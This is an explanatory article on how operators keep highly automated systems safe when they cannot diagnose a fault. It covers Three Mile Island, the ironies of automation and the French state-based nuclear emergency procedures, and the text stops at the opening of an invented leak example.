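# Controlling highly automated systems when operators no longer understand the cause: state-based procedures, degraded modes and human fallback

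## How operators lose track of causes while control must continue

Nuclear reactors, airliners, power grids and driverless taxis run most of the time without anyone touching the controls. When something breaks, the people supervising them may have to act before they know what has gone wrong. They cannot always stop to work it out, because a reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down and an aircraft has to stay in the air. Engineers therefore write procedures based on the system's present condition rather than the fault behind it, build simple automatic backups, and arrange for trained people to take control.

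At such moments, operators lack causal understanding. They do not know the chain of events and actions that led to the present situation well enough to predict what an action will do. This can happen even with dozens of working gauges in front of them, as it did in 1979 at Three Mile Island, in the accident that led the nuclear industry to rewrite its emergency procedures.

### Three Mile Island

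Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor. In this type, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, the hot water boils a separate supply of water, and the resulting steam drives the turbine. The pressuriser, a tank on the reactor's own loop, holds water with a cushion of steam above it that sets the pressure of the whole loop. A relief valve at the top lets steam out if the pressure climbs too high.

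At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the loop rose and the relief valve opened. It should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the crew's instruments indicated the valve was closed. The indicator lamp followed the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

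Coolant was now escaping through an opening the crew did not know about. Pressure fell, and after about two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically and injected water at high pressure, which was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The control room had no gauge for the level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel is always full in normal operation, so the crew relied on the pressurizer level instead. They took the high level to mean that the loop was full and that the emergency pumps were about to overfill it. Between four and five minutes into the accident, they stopped one pump and throttled the flow from the other.

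The loop was losing water, and as the pressure dropped, the remaining water began to boil. Steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the total amount of water fell. The main coolant pumps then began to vibrate. Fearing damage, the crew switched off two pumps after 73 minutes and the other two about half an hour later. With the pumps off, the steam and water separated, the level in the vessel dropped and the core overheated. Switching off the pumps would have been tolerable if the loop had been full, because hot water can circulate through a core without them. At 142 minutes someone closed a second valve in the relief line, which stopped the leak. By then it was too late to save the core, and part of it melted. The NRC describes the radioactive releases as very small, with no detectable effects on health.

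Each of these actions makes sense if the valve is closed and the loop is full, which the crew believed for more than two hours.

An earlier crew had held the same belief. Mike Derivan was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, a sister plant in Ohio, when almost the same sequence began there on 24 September 1977. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan recalls that his crew also turned off the emergency injection as the pressurizer level rose, and that all five licensed operators involved went along with it. After about twenty minutes he worked out what was happening, and the plant came through. But Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 percent of full power, so his crew had far less heat to remove and more time to correct the mistake.

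Derivan blames the training. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed both reactors, taught operators never to let the emergency pumps fill the pressurizer completely, because without its steam cushion, pressure in the loop can swing violently. Anyone who broke the rule failed the company's certification exam. The rule works for a leak in the water-filled part of the loop, where pressure and level fall together. The company had not understood that a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer makes them move in opposite directions. In November 1977, after the Ohio event and sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, one of its engineers suggested new guidelines on when to stop injection. A colleague replied within ten days that the crew had responded correctly, given their training, and assumed that pressure and level would move the same way.

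Derivan is not a neutral witness, because he made the same move himself. He suspects that the official investigators chose to spare the company, but admits this is speculation. The memos are harder to dismiss, as is the fact that about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice, which individual carelessness does not explain well.

*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the NRC's own inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, supports the same conclusion. The team built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs, and the crew who had been on duty led a walk-through of their first 150 minutes. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. Simulator practice took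 up only 5 percent of training time, although the training programme complied fully with government standards. The emergency procedures offered no systematic way to diagnose a problem, and it was unclear which procedure applied to which situation. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from equipment, information, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. They quote the presidential commission on the accident as agreeing with them, but the commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor. It then listed much the same influences behind that action, so the two bodies disagree about blame but hardly at all about what happened.

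### Four ways to lose the cause

Operators can lose track of the cause when instruments mislead them, when failures interact, when automation makes corrections that nobody sees, or when nobody can follow how learned components produce their outputs. One accident may involve several of these.

A working instrument can still mislead operators. EG&G Idaho, a government contractor, later examined the pressurizer level readings from the first 1,000 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. In experiments that replayed the accident, the level behaved very much as the recorded one had, which suggests that the crew drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate gauge. The valve lamp misled them in a similar way. It correctly showed that a command had been sent, but the crew took it as evidence of the valve's position. Replacing the gauge and lamp with new ones of the same design would not have helped.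 The crew needed a direct measurement of what they were trying to infer, or at least a second measurement that would have contradicted their inference.

Interacting failures are harder to diagnose because there may be no single cause. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Almost eleven months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing voltage regulation practices, rapid drops in output and generators that disconnected. ENTSO-E's web page *28 April 2025 Blackout* adds that a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage had never before been part of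 a blackout in the continental European grid. Control-room staff therefore had no earlier case to recognise. Even with a complete display of voltages across Spain, they would have had only about 90 seconds to diagnose a failure that the panel took most of a year to explain.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Most automatic control is feedback control, in which a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak while a controller holds its level steady. The controller keeps opening the inlet valve further, so the level reading stays flat. When the valve reaches its limit, the level drops, and the operator first sees signs of a problem that may be hours old. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. She wanted automatic systems to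 monitor for unusual movements in the variables, and to fail obviously rather than gracefully. Engineers commonly favor graceful degradation, and it often benefits the passenger or customer, but it makes faults harder for the operator to notice.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. The count shows that the problem is real, but it does not give a rate or account for the accidents that the same automation prevented.

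Engineers can look up the rules of conventional automation after an event, but a component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network, has no comparable list. If a learned driver-assistance system brakes on an empty road, the driver cannot find the rule it followed, and perhaps the manufacturer cannot either. Endsley points out that even developers often do not know which features of a situation such a component relies on. Users form their own understanding of it from experience. That understanding is often wrong, and it can become outdated without their noticing if the component keeps learning. She cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45 percent reported that they had become more complacent. These self-reports show only that confidence and inattention occurred together, not how well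 the drivers understood the system. Her low opinion of what AI could do in 2023 has dated fast, but her argument about opacity does not depend on it, because a component can become far more capable without becoming easier to inspect.

### Rare hard cases and too little practice

Better displays would help with some of this, but Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about chemical and other process plants, argued that the trouble starts earlier, when designers divide the work. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not think how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. A more advanced control system may therefore depend more on its operator, which is the irony her title refers to.

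Bainbridge notes that experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so operators who have spent years watching an automated plant may have become inexperienced again. They take over when something is already wrong, and then cannot tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

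Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators also lose short-term knowledge when they are not in active control. An operator in active control keeps a running mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions he has already worked through. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator called to the controls by an alarm does not have that time, and at first can decide only on minimal information.

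Bainbridge thought it impossible for operators to keep paying attention to a system where very little happens. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot do so for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Written instructions help only partly, because they cannot cover every case. Managers train operators to follow the instructions but also expect them to notice where the instructions fall short.

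When she wrote, many automated plants still had supervisors who had once run them by hand, and she worried that these plants were relying on skills the next generation would never acquire. She based her argument on other people's studies and included few measurements of her own, but researchers have since reported losses of manual skill in fields including aviation and driving.

Endsley (2017) generalized this worry in *From Here to Autonomy* as the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to succeed if they have to take over. Operators stay alert and in practice when automation fails every week, but not when it fails once in five years, and that one failure will probably be of a kind that nobody foresaw.

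Automation can still make a system safer overall while its operators become worse at intervening. In a hypothetical example, a crew steps in 100 times a year and mishandles one intervention in 1,000, which averages one failure every ten years. Better automation cuts the interventions to one a year, but the crew, now out of practice, mishandles one in 20, which averages one failure every twenty years. The failure rate has halved, even though the crew is fifty times more likely to mishandle each intervention. Someone who looks only at the accident record will miss this decline and may go on counting the crew as a dependable last defence.

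The crew also cannot be relied on to report the decline. Endsley cites a pooled analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness matched objective measures very poorly. People slow down and look for more information only when they know they are confused. Otherwise they carry on, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

### Acting before the diagnosis

Bainbridge distinguished between stabilising the process, which calls for skill at the controls, and diagnosing the fault, which calls for knowledge and time to think. Her advice on dividing these jobs between people and machines depends mostly on speed and the cost of stopping. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then shut it down by hand. A failure that develops within seconds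 needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought the plant should not be built if no such response is possible and the potential harm is unacceptable. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

A safety function is a job that must continue whatever else fails. For a reactor, these jobs are keeping it shut down, removing its heat and keeping its radioactive material inside. The design basis is the set of events and conditions that the designers built the system to withstand. Derivan argues that once the crews at both plants turned off injection during that kind of leak, they had left the design basis without knowing it, and nobody could have told them what would happen next.

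Fallback is the simpler controller, written procedure or person that takes over when normal automatic control is no longer dependable. It may first put the system in a degraded mode, a defined way of running with fewer functions, tighter limits or less automation. For example, a train may continue at low speed after its signalling fails. The aim is often to reach a safe state, such as a driverless car stopped at the roadside, which the system can hold at acceptably low risk while people look for the cause. Switching a system off does not always make it safe. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but the core still melted because nuclear fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, and that heat has to be removed.

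These terms separate decisions that need a diagnosis from those that need only the present state of the system. The crew at Three Mile Island faced both kinds. They had to know where the water was escaping to close the second valve in the relief line, but they could have left the emergency pumps running without knowing, because the core needed water whichever pipe or valve was leaking. Derivan reports general agreement that the event would have been insignificant if the pumps had stayed on. A diagnosis may also not be enough. Even after Derivan's own crew understood why the pressurizer level was so high, they were reluctant to restart the injection because the gauge still read high and they had been trained to keep it off.

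Operators can still be misled when they respond to the present state without looking for its cause. The rule that misled both crews, to cut injection when the pressurizer level rises, required no diagnosis from the operators. The procedure writers had assumed that a high level means plenty of water, and the crews relied on that assumption when they followed the rule. A procedure that spares operators from finding the cause therefore depends heavily on what its writers chose to have them measure, and on whether one reading alone can trigger an action.

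## Choosing what a procedure responds to: events, symptoms, functions or states

Before engineers write an emergency procedure, they have to decide what will trigger each action. The pressurizer rule used a single reading, but most emergency procedures of that period required the crew to decide which accident they were in and then open the matching instructions.

After Three Mile Island several countries developed alternatives, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency of the United Nations system, brought experts together to compare them. The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) distinguishes four approaches:

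- Event-based procedures start from the initiating event, such as a particular pipe break. The crew identifies the event, or at least the class it belongs to, and takes the actions written for it.
- Symptom-based procedures link each measured quantity directly to the actions that bring it back within its limits. They treat each symptom independently.
- Function-based procedures combine all the measurements that bear on one safety function, such as heat removal, and give actions to restore it. They treat each function independently.
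- State-based procedures combine the measurements for all the functions into one description of the plant's condition. Each condition has its own actions, however the plant got there.

The IAEA considered symptom-based, function-based and state-based procedures very similar, differing mainly in how far they combine measurements. Its current safety guide on operating procedures has only two labels, event based and symptom based, and the second covers procedures that track safety functions and the state of the plant. In modern regulations, "symptom based" therefore rarely refers to a procedure that ties one action to one gauge.

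### One leak, four procedures

Suppose a pressurised water reactor has shut down, the pressure in its coolant loop is falling, and the emergency pumps are injecting water. The loop is losing coolant, but the crew does not know where. A pipe may have broken inside the containment (the sealed building around the reactor), a relief valve may have stuck open, or a steam generator tube may have burst, leaking radioactive water into the steam circuit, which runs outside the containment.

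Event-based procedures require the crew to identify the fault first. One reactor type in the IAEA's survey used wired logic and signal lamps for this. Separate lamps indicated small, medium and large leaks, stuck-open pressurizer valves and burst steam generator tubes, and the designers cross-connected the circuits so that only one lamp could light at a time. Some lamps stood for combinations of faults, but only those the designers had listed. Once the crew has identified the fault correctly, the procedure gives them a complete route to a safe shutdown. For a burst tube, they isolate the damaged steam generator and lower the pressure in the loop until the leak stops. For a broken pipe, they keep injecting water and later switch the pumps to reuse what has collected at the bottom of the containment. If they misidentify the fault, they may follow every step correctly and still carry out the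 wrong recovery.

A symptom-based procedure requires much less of the crew, who only have to see that a reading has left its limits. Another reactor type in the survey had one procedure for too little subcooling margin (the gap between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point), one for too little heat passing to the steam generators and one for too much. The leak would lower the pressure and shrink the margin, and the crew would inject water regardless of where the opening was. Symptom-based procedures are harder to apply when two readings call for opposite actions, as at Three Mile Island, where the high pressurizer level called for less injection and the lost subcooling margin called for more. For the reactor type in the survey, crews were to apply the procedures one at a time in a fixed order. The set also kept a separate procedure for a burst tube, so it was not purely symptom-based.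 In 1983 the NRC's staff judged symptom-based guidelines for Babcock & Wilcox reactors a significant improvement on existing procedures, noting that they addressed multiple failures and tolerated operator error.

With function-based procedures, the crew judges whether the loop holds enough water from all the relevant readings, including pressure, temperature and level. A full pressurizer would not reassure them if the coolant was about to boil. They then restore the function by any means that still works, such as starting a spare pump when another has failed. But restoring one function can harm another. If a steam generator tube has burst, injecting more water refills the loop but also drives more radioactive water into the steam generator. The IAEA asked procedure writers to define functions so that restoring one has little effect on the rest. This is only partly possible, because the same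 water cools the core, sets the pressure and carries radioactivity out through the leak.

State-based procedures deal with the functions together. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for the EPR reactor design in Britain, lists the strategies for each condition. With injection running and some functions degraded, the crew takes the plant quickly to cold shutdown. If the loop is severely short of water, they maximise injection while cooling and depressurising the loop. If the readings show water passing from the loop into a steam generator, they switch to a strategy for stopping that leak. They reassess the plant's state continuously and can change strategy without explaining how the plant reached that state. The method fails if a bad measurement leads the crew to misidentify the state, or if two situations that need different actions give the same readings on every instrument.

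### Why a list of events runs out

*La conduite incidentelle et accidentelle*, a textbook chapter from the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), treats Three Mile Island as a combination of three failures: the stuck valve, the temporary loss of water to the steam generators and the loss of emergency injection. French designers had written procedures for single events, and later for some combined failures, such as the loss of every train of a redundant system, but they could not write procedures for every combination.

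The number of procedures grows quickly when they must cover combinations of failures. Suppose a designer lists 20 possible failures, including operator mistakes. Twenty procedures cover the single failures, but there are also 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 possible triples, so a complete set for up to three failures has 1,350 procedures. The order of failures can matter too. A plant that loses its emergency pumps before a leak begins is in a different position from one that loses them six hours after it begins, when the core gives off less heat. If order matters, there are 380 pairs and 6,840 triples.

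These figures are upper limits. In many pairs the second failure does not change what the crew should do, and other pairs are too unlikely to justify a procedure. The IAEA suggested using risk assessment to decide which cases to cover. But when a single flood or power cut can disable several systems at once, multiplying their separate failure rates makes a fairly likely combination look very unlikely.

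ASNR argues that, as the number of procedures grew, it would become practically impossible for the crew to diagnose the accident and choose the right procedure, and the plant would have to keep every procedure up to date.

Crews using the older procedures diagnosed the problem at the start, by finding an event on the list that could explain the main readings. At that point they may not have had enough information to tell similar events apart. In the example, a broken pipe and a burst tube may both begin with falling pressure, and the signs that separate them, such as radiation in the steam line, may take longer to appear. ASNR adds that crews had no means of reopening the diagnosis if the plant did not then behave as expected. According to the IAEA's current guide, event-based procedures also have no links between them, so a crew facing a steam line break together with a loss of coolant has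 no predefined method for dealing with both.

Better writing can solve part of this problem. Writers can add checkpoints, such as an instruction to return to the diagnosis if pressure has not recovered after ten minutes, and links between procedures. This is far less work than writing 1,140 new procedures. It helps a crew that chose the wrong event from the list, but a crew whose accident is not on the list will return to the diagnosis and again find nothing that fits.

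### Whether the states are few enough

The state-based approach replaces the list of accidents with a list of plant conditions. According to the IAEA, its advantage is that the number of possible states, "in the sense of required actions", is finite. AREVA NP and EDF similarly write that unlimited combinations of failures lead to a limited number of physical states. But pressure and temperature vary continuously, so the number of states has no natural limit. Procedure writers make it finite by dividing each measurement into bands, though the resulting number can still be far too large.

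The French method uses six functions. If each is graded as normal, degraded or lost, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, and a fourth grade would raise that to 4,096. No crew could use 729 separate procedures, so the method works only if many combinations require the same action.

Ranking the functions is one way to reduce the number of procedures. If the crew always deals with the highest-ranked function that is not normal, each of the six functions needs one procedure for when it is degraded and another for when it is lost. With one more for normal operation, the total is 13. A seventh function would add only two procedures, even though it would triple the number of combinations. However, the crew leaves the lower-ranked functions alone for the moment, which is acceptable only if they can wait and the first action does not make them worse.

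The EPR design has eight strategies for accidents with the reactor's loop closed. If each of its six functions had three grades, there would be 729 combinations, or about 91 per strategy on average. Ten more strategies cover lesser incidents, an open loop and the fuel pool, but a crew can still learn all 18.

According to ASNR, the French designers decided which states could share an action by looking for actions that improve the situation for every event leading to a given state, without compromising what comes afterwards. They kept states apart only where the actions differed. A burst tube, for example, can leave the loop as short of water as a broken pipe would, but the crew also has to deal with the damaged steam generator. The EPR therefore has a separate strategy for a burst tube, which the crew enters when measurements show that the steam generator no longer holds back water from the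 loop. The measured state thus includes the one fact about the cause that changes the action.

This depends on someone having thought of the distinction and installed an instrument that can detect it. In *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* (1983), the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates accepted that symptom- and function-based guidance could work in theory, but worried that different accidents with similar symptoms would leave operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. They proposed that reviewers trace accident sequences through the operators' possible actions to check that the guidance worked whichever failure had started the sequence. The IAEA's current guide similarly recommends that analysts show that the actions for each safety function are sufficient for the most severe challenge to that function.

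Somebody therefore still has to work through the events. It is much better for procedure writers to do this over months, concentrating on the worst case in each group, than for a crew to do it in a few minutes. The writers can still miss an accident that nobody has imagined, but a general action has some chance of working there, and a better one than an event-based procedure written for a different accident. An action strong enough for the worst case, such as a large leak, may also be excessive for a small one.

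### What a correct diagnosis is worth

A crew that knows the cause can do better than a general response. If they know that a tube has burst, they can concentrate on stopping the leak, whereas a crew that only keeps the loop full protects the core but may prolong the leak into the steam circuit. The IAEA acknowledged this in 1985, writing that an action to protect a safety function "need not be an optimum response", because its purpose is to keep the plant safe until the crew has diagnosed enough to begin the best recovery. The current guide instead describes symptom-based procedures as helping to identify the optimum actions without a diagnosis. The older wording is easier to defend, because an action that has to suit every cause of a state will seldom be the best one for each.

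How much this matters depends on how often crews diagnose correctly and what happens when they do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response matched to the true cause results in 1 unit of harm, a general response in 3 units, and a response matched to the wrong cause in 20. If the crew is right with probability p, acting on the diagnosis results in p + 20(1 − p) units on average. This is less than 3 only if p is greater than 17/19, or about 89 percent. If a wrong match resulted in only 5 units of harm, the crew would need to be right more than half the time. Real crews can correct themselves, which favours diagnosis, but the plant may deteriorate while they deliberate, which favours the general response.

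Crews can recognise some events almost at once, such as a total loss of mains and backup electricity or a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. The IAEA recommended dedicated procedures that the crew enters as soon as such a failure is evident. A general response offers little benefit when the diagnosis takes seconds and is hardly ever wrong.

### Combining approaches, and the conflict this creates

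The IAEA therefore recommended using both kinds of procedure. After a shutdown, the crew starts with immediate actions that do not require knowing the event in detail. They then diagnose the event and follow the procedure for it, while someone keeps checking the plant's safety functions or overall state. In one country that person was a shift technical adviser, who could order the operators to abandon their event-based procedure when the plant met certain criteria. A separate observer may catch a mistake shared by the whole crew, such as the one at Davis-Besse, but will not catch an instrument error if he relies on the same instrument.

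Event-based and function-based procedures can contradict each other. For example, a crew that has correctly diagnosed a burst tube may be reducing injection to lower the pressure when the water in the loop drops below its limit. The procedure for water inventory then calls for more injection. The IAEA gave restoring a critical safety function priority over every other procedure. In one of its examples, the crew stops the event-based actions, restores the function and then diagnoses the event again. The crew does not necessarily return to the procedure it left.

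This puts protecting the core ahead of stopping the leak, which is sensible because a damaged core would release far more radioactivity. If the limit that triggers the switch is too sensitive, a crew will abandon a recovery that was working, and may go back and forth as each procedure undoes the effects of the other. A crew that has misdiagnosed the accident will stay with the wrong procedure for too long if the limit is too slack. If two functions cross their limits together, the priority rule does not settle which comes first, so the procedure writers have to rank the functions or plan for the combined state.

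Regulators have since moved further away from event-based procedures. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), a common standard from an association of European nuclear regulators, calls for symptom-based procedures, alone or combined with event-based ones, for accidents within the design basis. For accidents beyond the design basis that have not yet severely damaged the fuel, it requires symptom-based procedures unless the operator can justify an event-based approach. The IAEA's guide still permits either approach within the design basis, with a preference for symptom-based procedures. These standards reflect what regulators expect to work, but only trials with crews can show how well people use the procedures.

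### Making the choice

Designers should first ask whether one action is acceptable for every cause of a given state. If it is, the crew can act first and diagnose later. If not, designers should look for a measurement that distinguishes the causes, as they did for the burst tube. Without one, the crew has to diagnose the cause first, and the design has to give them time to do so. A rule based on a single symptom is enough only where one quantity alone determines the action. Changing the type of procedure will not make a system safe if the crew has neither time to diagnose nor a trustworthy measurement of the system's state.

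| Question for the designer | Favours an event-based procedure | Favours a function- or state-based procedure | What to do in a mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much time is there for diagnosis? | More than a reliable diagnosis takes, or the event is obvious at once | Less than a reliable diagnosis takes | Hold the system steady with a general action, then diagnose |
| What does a wrong diagnosis cost? | Little, and the crew can notice and reverse it | Severe or irreversible harm | Add checkpoints for reopening the diagnosis, and have a second person monitor the safety functions |
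| How well can instruments measure the state? | Poorly, but there is separate, reliable evidence of the event | Well, with independent readings for each function | Add instruments, or group the states they cannot tell apart if one action is safe for all of them |
| Does one action suit every cause of the state? | No, different causes need conflicting actions | Yes, it is acceptable for all of them, even if it is not the best for each | Measure the fact that separates the causes and split the state in two |

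## Writing state-based procedures: the French and American nuclear methods

Designers of state-based procedures have to work out which states the plant can be in and what the crew should do in each. Électricité de France (EDF), the French power utility, and Framatome, which built its reactors, proposed a method for this. According to ASNR, they first discussed it with the French safety authorities in 1984. The resulting *approche par états* (APE, or "state approach") gradually replaced event-based procedures across France's reactors. Crews at American plants designed by Westinghouse instead start from the event, but they also monitor the plant's state and must drop the event-based procedure if that state becomes bad enough.

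### Finding the states

The French engineers started from conservation laws, which hold whatever has broken. They drew up balances of mass, energy and momentum for each large component and traced the flow of heat. The fuel produces heat, the coolant carries it round the loop, and the steam generators remove it. Any heat they do not remove warms the loop. Suppose a reactor still produces 30 megawatts of heat after shutdown, its steam generators remove only 20, and the loop holds 250 tonnes of water. The other 10 megawatts warm the water by roughly 26 °C an hour, ignoring the heat absorbed by the metal. The loop warms at the same rate whether the cause is a failed pump, a closed valve or an empty tank.

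For each part of the balance, the engineers listed configurations that together covered every physical possibility. They worked out the range over which each cooling state stays stable and which other states it can turn into.

The engineers then looked for measurable quantities that would distinguish these states, such as pressures, water levels, temperatures, their rates of change, and radioactivity in the steam circuit. They could detect some conditions only by comparing two readings. For example, gas trapped in the loop hinders heat transfer to the steam generators, so they inferred its presence from the temperature difference between the water on the two sides of the generators.

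The instruments could not always distinguish between physically different states. When the work began, the reactors had no way to measure how much of the loop was steam, and the 900-megawatt units had no gauge for the water level in the vessel, which Three Mile Island had also lacked. The engineers therefore grouped some states together, which made the procedures less precise.

Next, the engineers gave each state an action that would help regardless of which event had caused it, and merged states that could share an action. The choice of action also depends on which systems still work. For example, a crew short of steam generator water needs a different action if the emergency feedwater pumps have failed too. Finally, the engineers specified the measurements and calculations that the control room needed to identify the state and check whether an action was working.

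That check makes the method a cycle. The crew assesses the state, picks a strategy, acts and assesses the state again, so it can correct a wrong choice on the next pass.

The French method groups the measurements into six state functions. EDF's *Conduite de la tranche* (2023), a chapter of the safety report for the EPR reactor at Flamanville in Normandy, lists the readings used for each when the reactor's loop is closed:

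| State function | Readings at Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|
| Core shut down (subcriticality), or its nuclear power | Neutron flux |
| Water in the reactor's loop | Boiling margin at the core outlet, and water level in the vessel |
| Removal of leftover heat from the loop | Loop pressure, with core outlet temperature or boiling margin |
| Integrity of the steam generators | Pressure and radioactivity in each one |
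| Water in the steam generators | Level in each one |
| Integrity of the containment | Pressure and radiation dose rate inside |

The boiling margin is also called the subcooling margin. At 85 bar water boils at 299 °C, so coolant leaving the core at 285 °C has a margin of 14 °C. The pressurizer level, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island, is not in the table. The crew at Flamanville needs two other readings, one of them from the vessel, to judge how much water the loop holds.

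While writing the procedures, EDF's engineers also check that the failure of one reading cannot make an accident unacceptably worse. If it could, they change the strategy or require a better instrument.

When the loop is open, for example for refuelling, the strategy depends only on how the plant was set up beforehand. In this case, EDF replaces the six functions with a few direct measurements of reactivity, cooling and containment.

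### Procedure U1 and the safety engineer

EDF first applied the method only to the worst situations. It kept its event-based procedures and added an "ultimate" procedure, U1, for cases that those procedures did not fit or could not control. U1 told the crew how best to use the steam generators, emergency injection, pressurizer relief valves and main coolant pumps, depending on the core outlet temperature and what was still working. It was meant to prevent core damage, or at least delay and limit it while people tried to recover the failed systems.

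The operators did not decide for themselves when to switch. A safety engineer came to the control room whenever the reactor tripped or the boiling margin fell below 20 °C. The engineer went repeatedly through a separate monitoring procedure, called SPI, until the plant returned to normal. It covered the steam generators, the water in the loop, the containment, whether the core was shut down, and whether the emergency systems had really started. In simplified form, the engineer told the operators to abandon their procedure for U1 after a reactor trip if any of these conditions held:

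- The temperature at the core outlet was above 350 °C.
- The boiling margin was below 10 °C and safety injection was unavailable.
- No steam generator could remove heat without giving off contaminated steam.
- The pressure and temperature of the loop were changing in an unfavourable way.
- The containment spray was unavailable while pressure, temperature or radioactivity in the containment was abnormal.

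Water boils at about 345 °C at the loop's normal pressure, so a reading above 350 °C means the core is almost certainly giving off steam. The second condition is more selective than an alarm on the boiling margin, because a leak can bring the loop to its boiling point while the emergency pumps are still keeping the core covered. In that case, the event-based procedure may be working well enough.

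At Three Mile Island, the coolant began to boil after the crew cut back the injection. If pumps the crew had throttled counted as unavailable injection, an engineer applying this second condition would have had reason to intervene long before anyone found the stuck valve.

ASNR gives several reasons for keeping these conditions separate instead of having EDF write them into every event-based procedure. The existing procedures could stay as they were and be developed independently, and the second check used a different logic and a different person. In practice, SPI usually confirmed the main actions slightly after the operators' own procedure had called for them. In some cases with several failures, it added a limited action, such as isolating a steam generator, without a change of procedure. After a switch to U1, the engineer continued monitoring with SPU, a version written for that situation.

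This arrangement covered mild accidents and very serious ones, but for those in between, the crew still depended on having chosen the right event. EDF closed the gap in stages. New reactors at Penly and Golfech started up in 1990 with broader state-based procedures. These covered the whole range from a reactor trip to the most degraded conditions, except when the reactor was already connected to its shutdown cooling system, and some event-based procedures remained for the time being. The next series, N4, used a generalised version from the start, which EDF later extended to open loops. EDF then brought the method to the other 1,300-megawatt units and retrained their operators. The 900-megawatt units followed from the late 1990s, once they had gauges for the water level in the vessel.

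The independent check still depends on having enough engineers. In 2022 ASN, the safety authority that preceded ASNR, inspected EDF's emergency operation, nearly always with an exercise in the control room or on a simulator. It found that crews applied the accident procedures satisfactorily, but that the documents still contained errors and imprecise passages despite considerable work to correct them. Several sites also had too few safety engineers. These exercises show whether a crew can follow the procedures, but they are weaker evidence of how it would cope with an accident that the procedure writers had not thought of.

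### From stabilisation to last-resort core protection

The settled French procedures include eight strategies for a closed loop that is not yet connected to the shutdown cooling system. ASNR lists them roughly in order of severity:

| Strategy | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Returns to normal operating conditions, or waits in a safe shutdown state |
| Gentle cooldown | Moves to a safe state for repairs, cooling by 14 or 28 °C per hour |
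| Fast cooldown | Moves quickly to a safe state, cooling by 56 °C per hour |
| Control of nuclear power | Adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, until the chain reaction stops |
| Reduction of an excessive boiling margin | Holds the temperature steady and lowers the pressure |
| Restoration of heat removal | Injects water while letting hot coolant out through the pressurizer valves |
| Restoration of water in the loop | Brings the level back at least to the pipes leading out of the vessel, then begins a fast cooldown |
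| Last-resort core protection | Adds water by every available means to prevent or delay melting |

To restore heat removal, the crew deliberately opens the top of the pressurizer, as happened by accident at Three Mile Island, so that escaping coolant carries heat away. This cools the core only while the injection pumps replace the lost water.

A large boiling margin is usually reassuring, but a very large one means that the loop is cold for its pressure. Cold water chills the inside of the thick steel vessel, which tends to shrink while the outer steel stays warm, and high pressure adds to the strain. The crew therefore reduces the margin by lowering the pressure, and stops cooling for the moment.

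The same stress is one reason not to cool at full speed every time. Cooling the loop by 110 °C, for example from 290 °C to 180 °C, takes 3.9 hours at 28 °C per hour and 2.0 hours at 56 °C per hour. If the loop leaks a steady 10 kilograms of water a second, it loses about 141 tonnes during the slower cooldown and 71 tonnes during the faster one. A real leak would slow down as the crew reduced the pressure. But the water also shrinks by about a sixth as it cools, and the pumps have to make up for this twice as quickly during the fast cooldown. The extra strain of fast cooling on the plant is justified only when a leak or a failing system limits the time available.

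### A leak that nobody finds

Suppose a reactor trips because the pressure in its loop is falling. The crew doesn't know that a seal on one of the main coolant pumps is leaking, or that an electrical breaker that supplies an injection pump is about to fail. This example uses the French strategies, but the readings, timings and switching points are invented.

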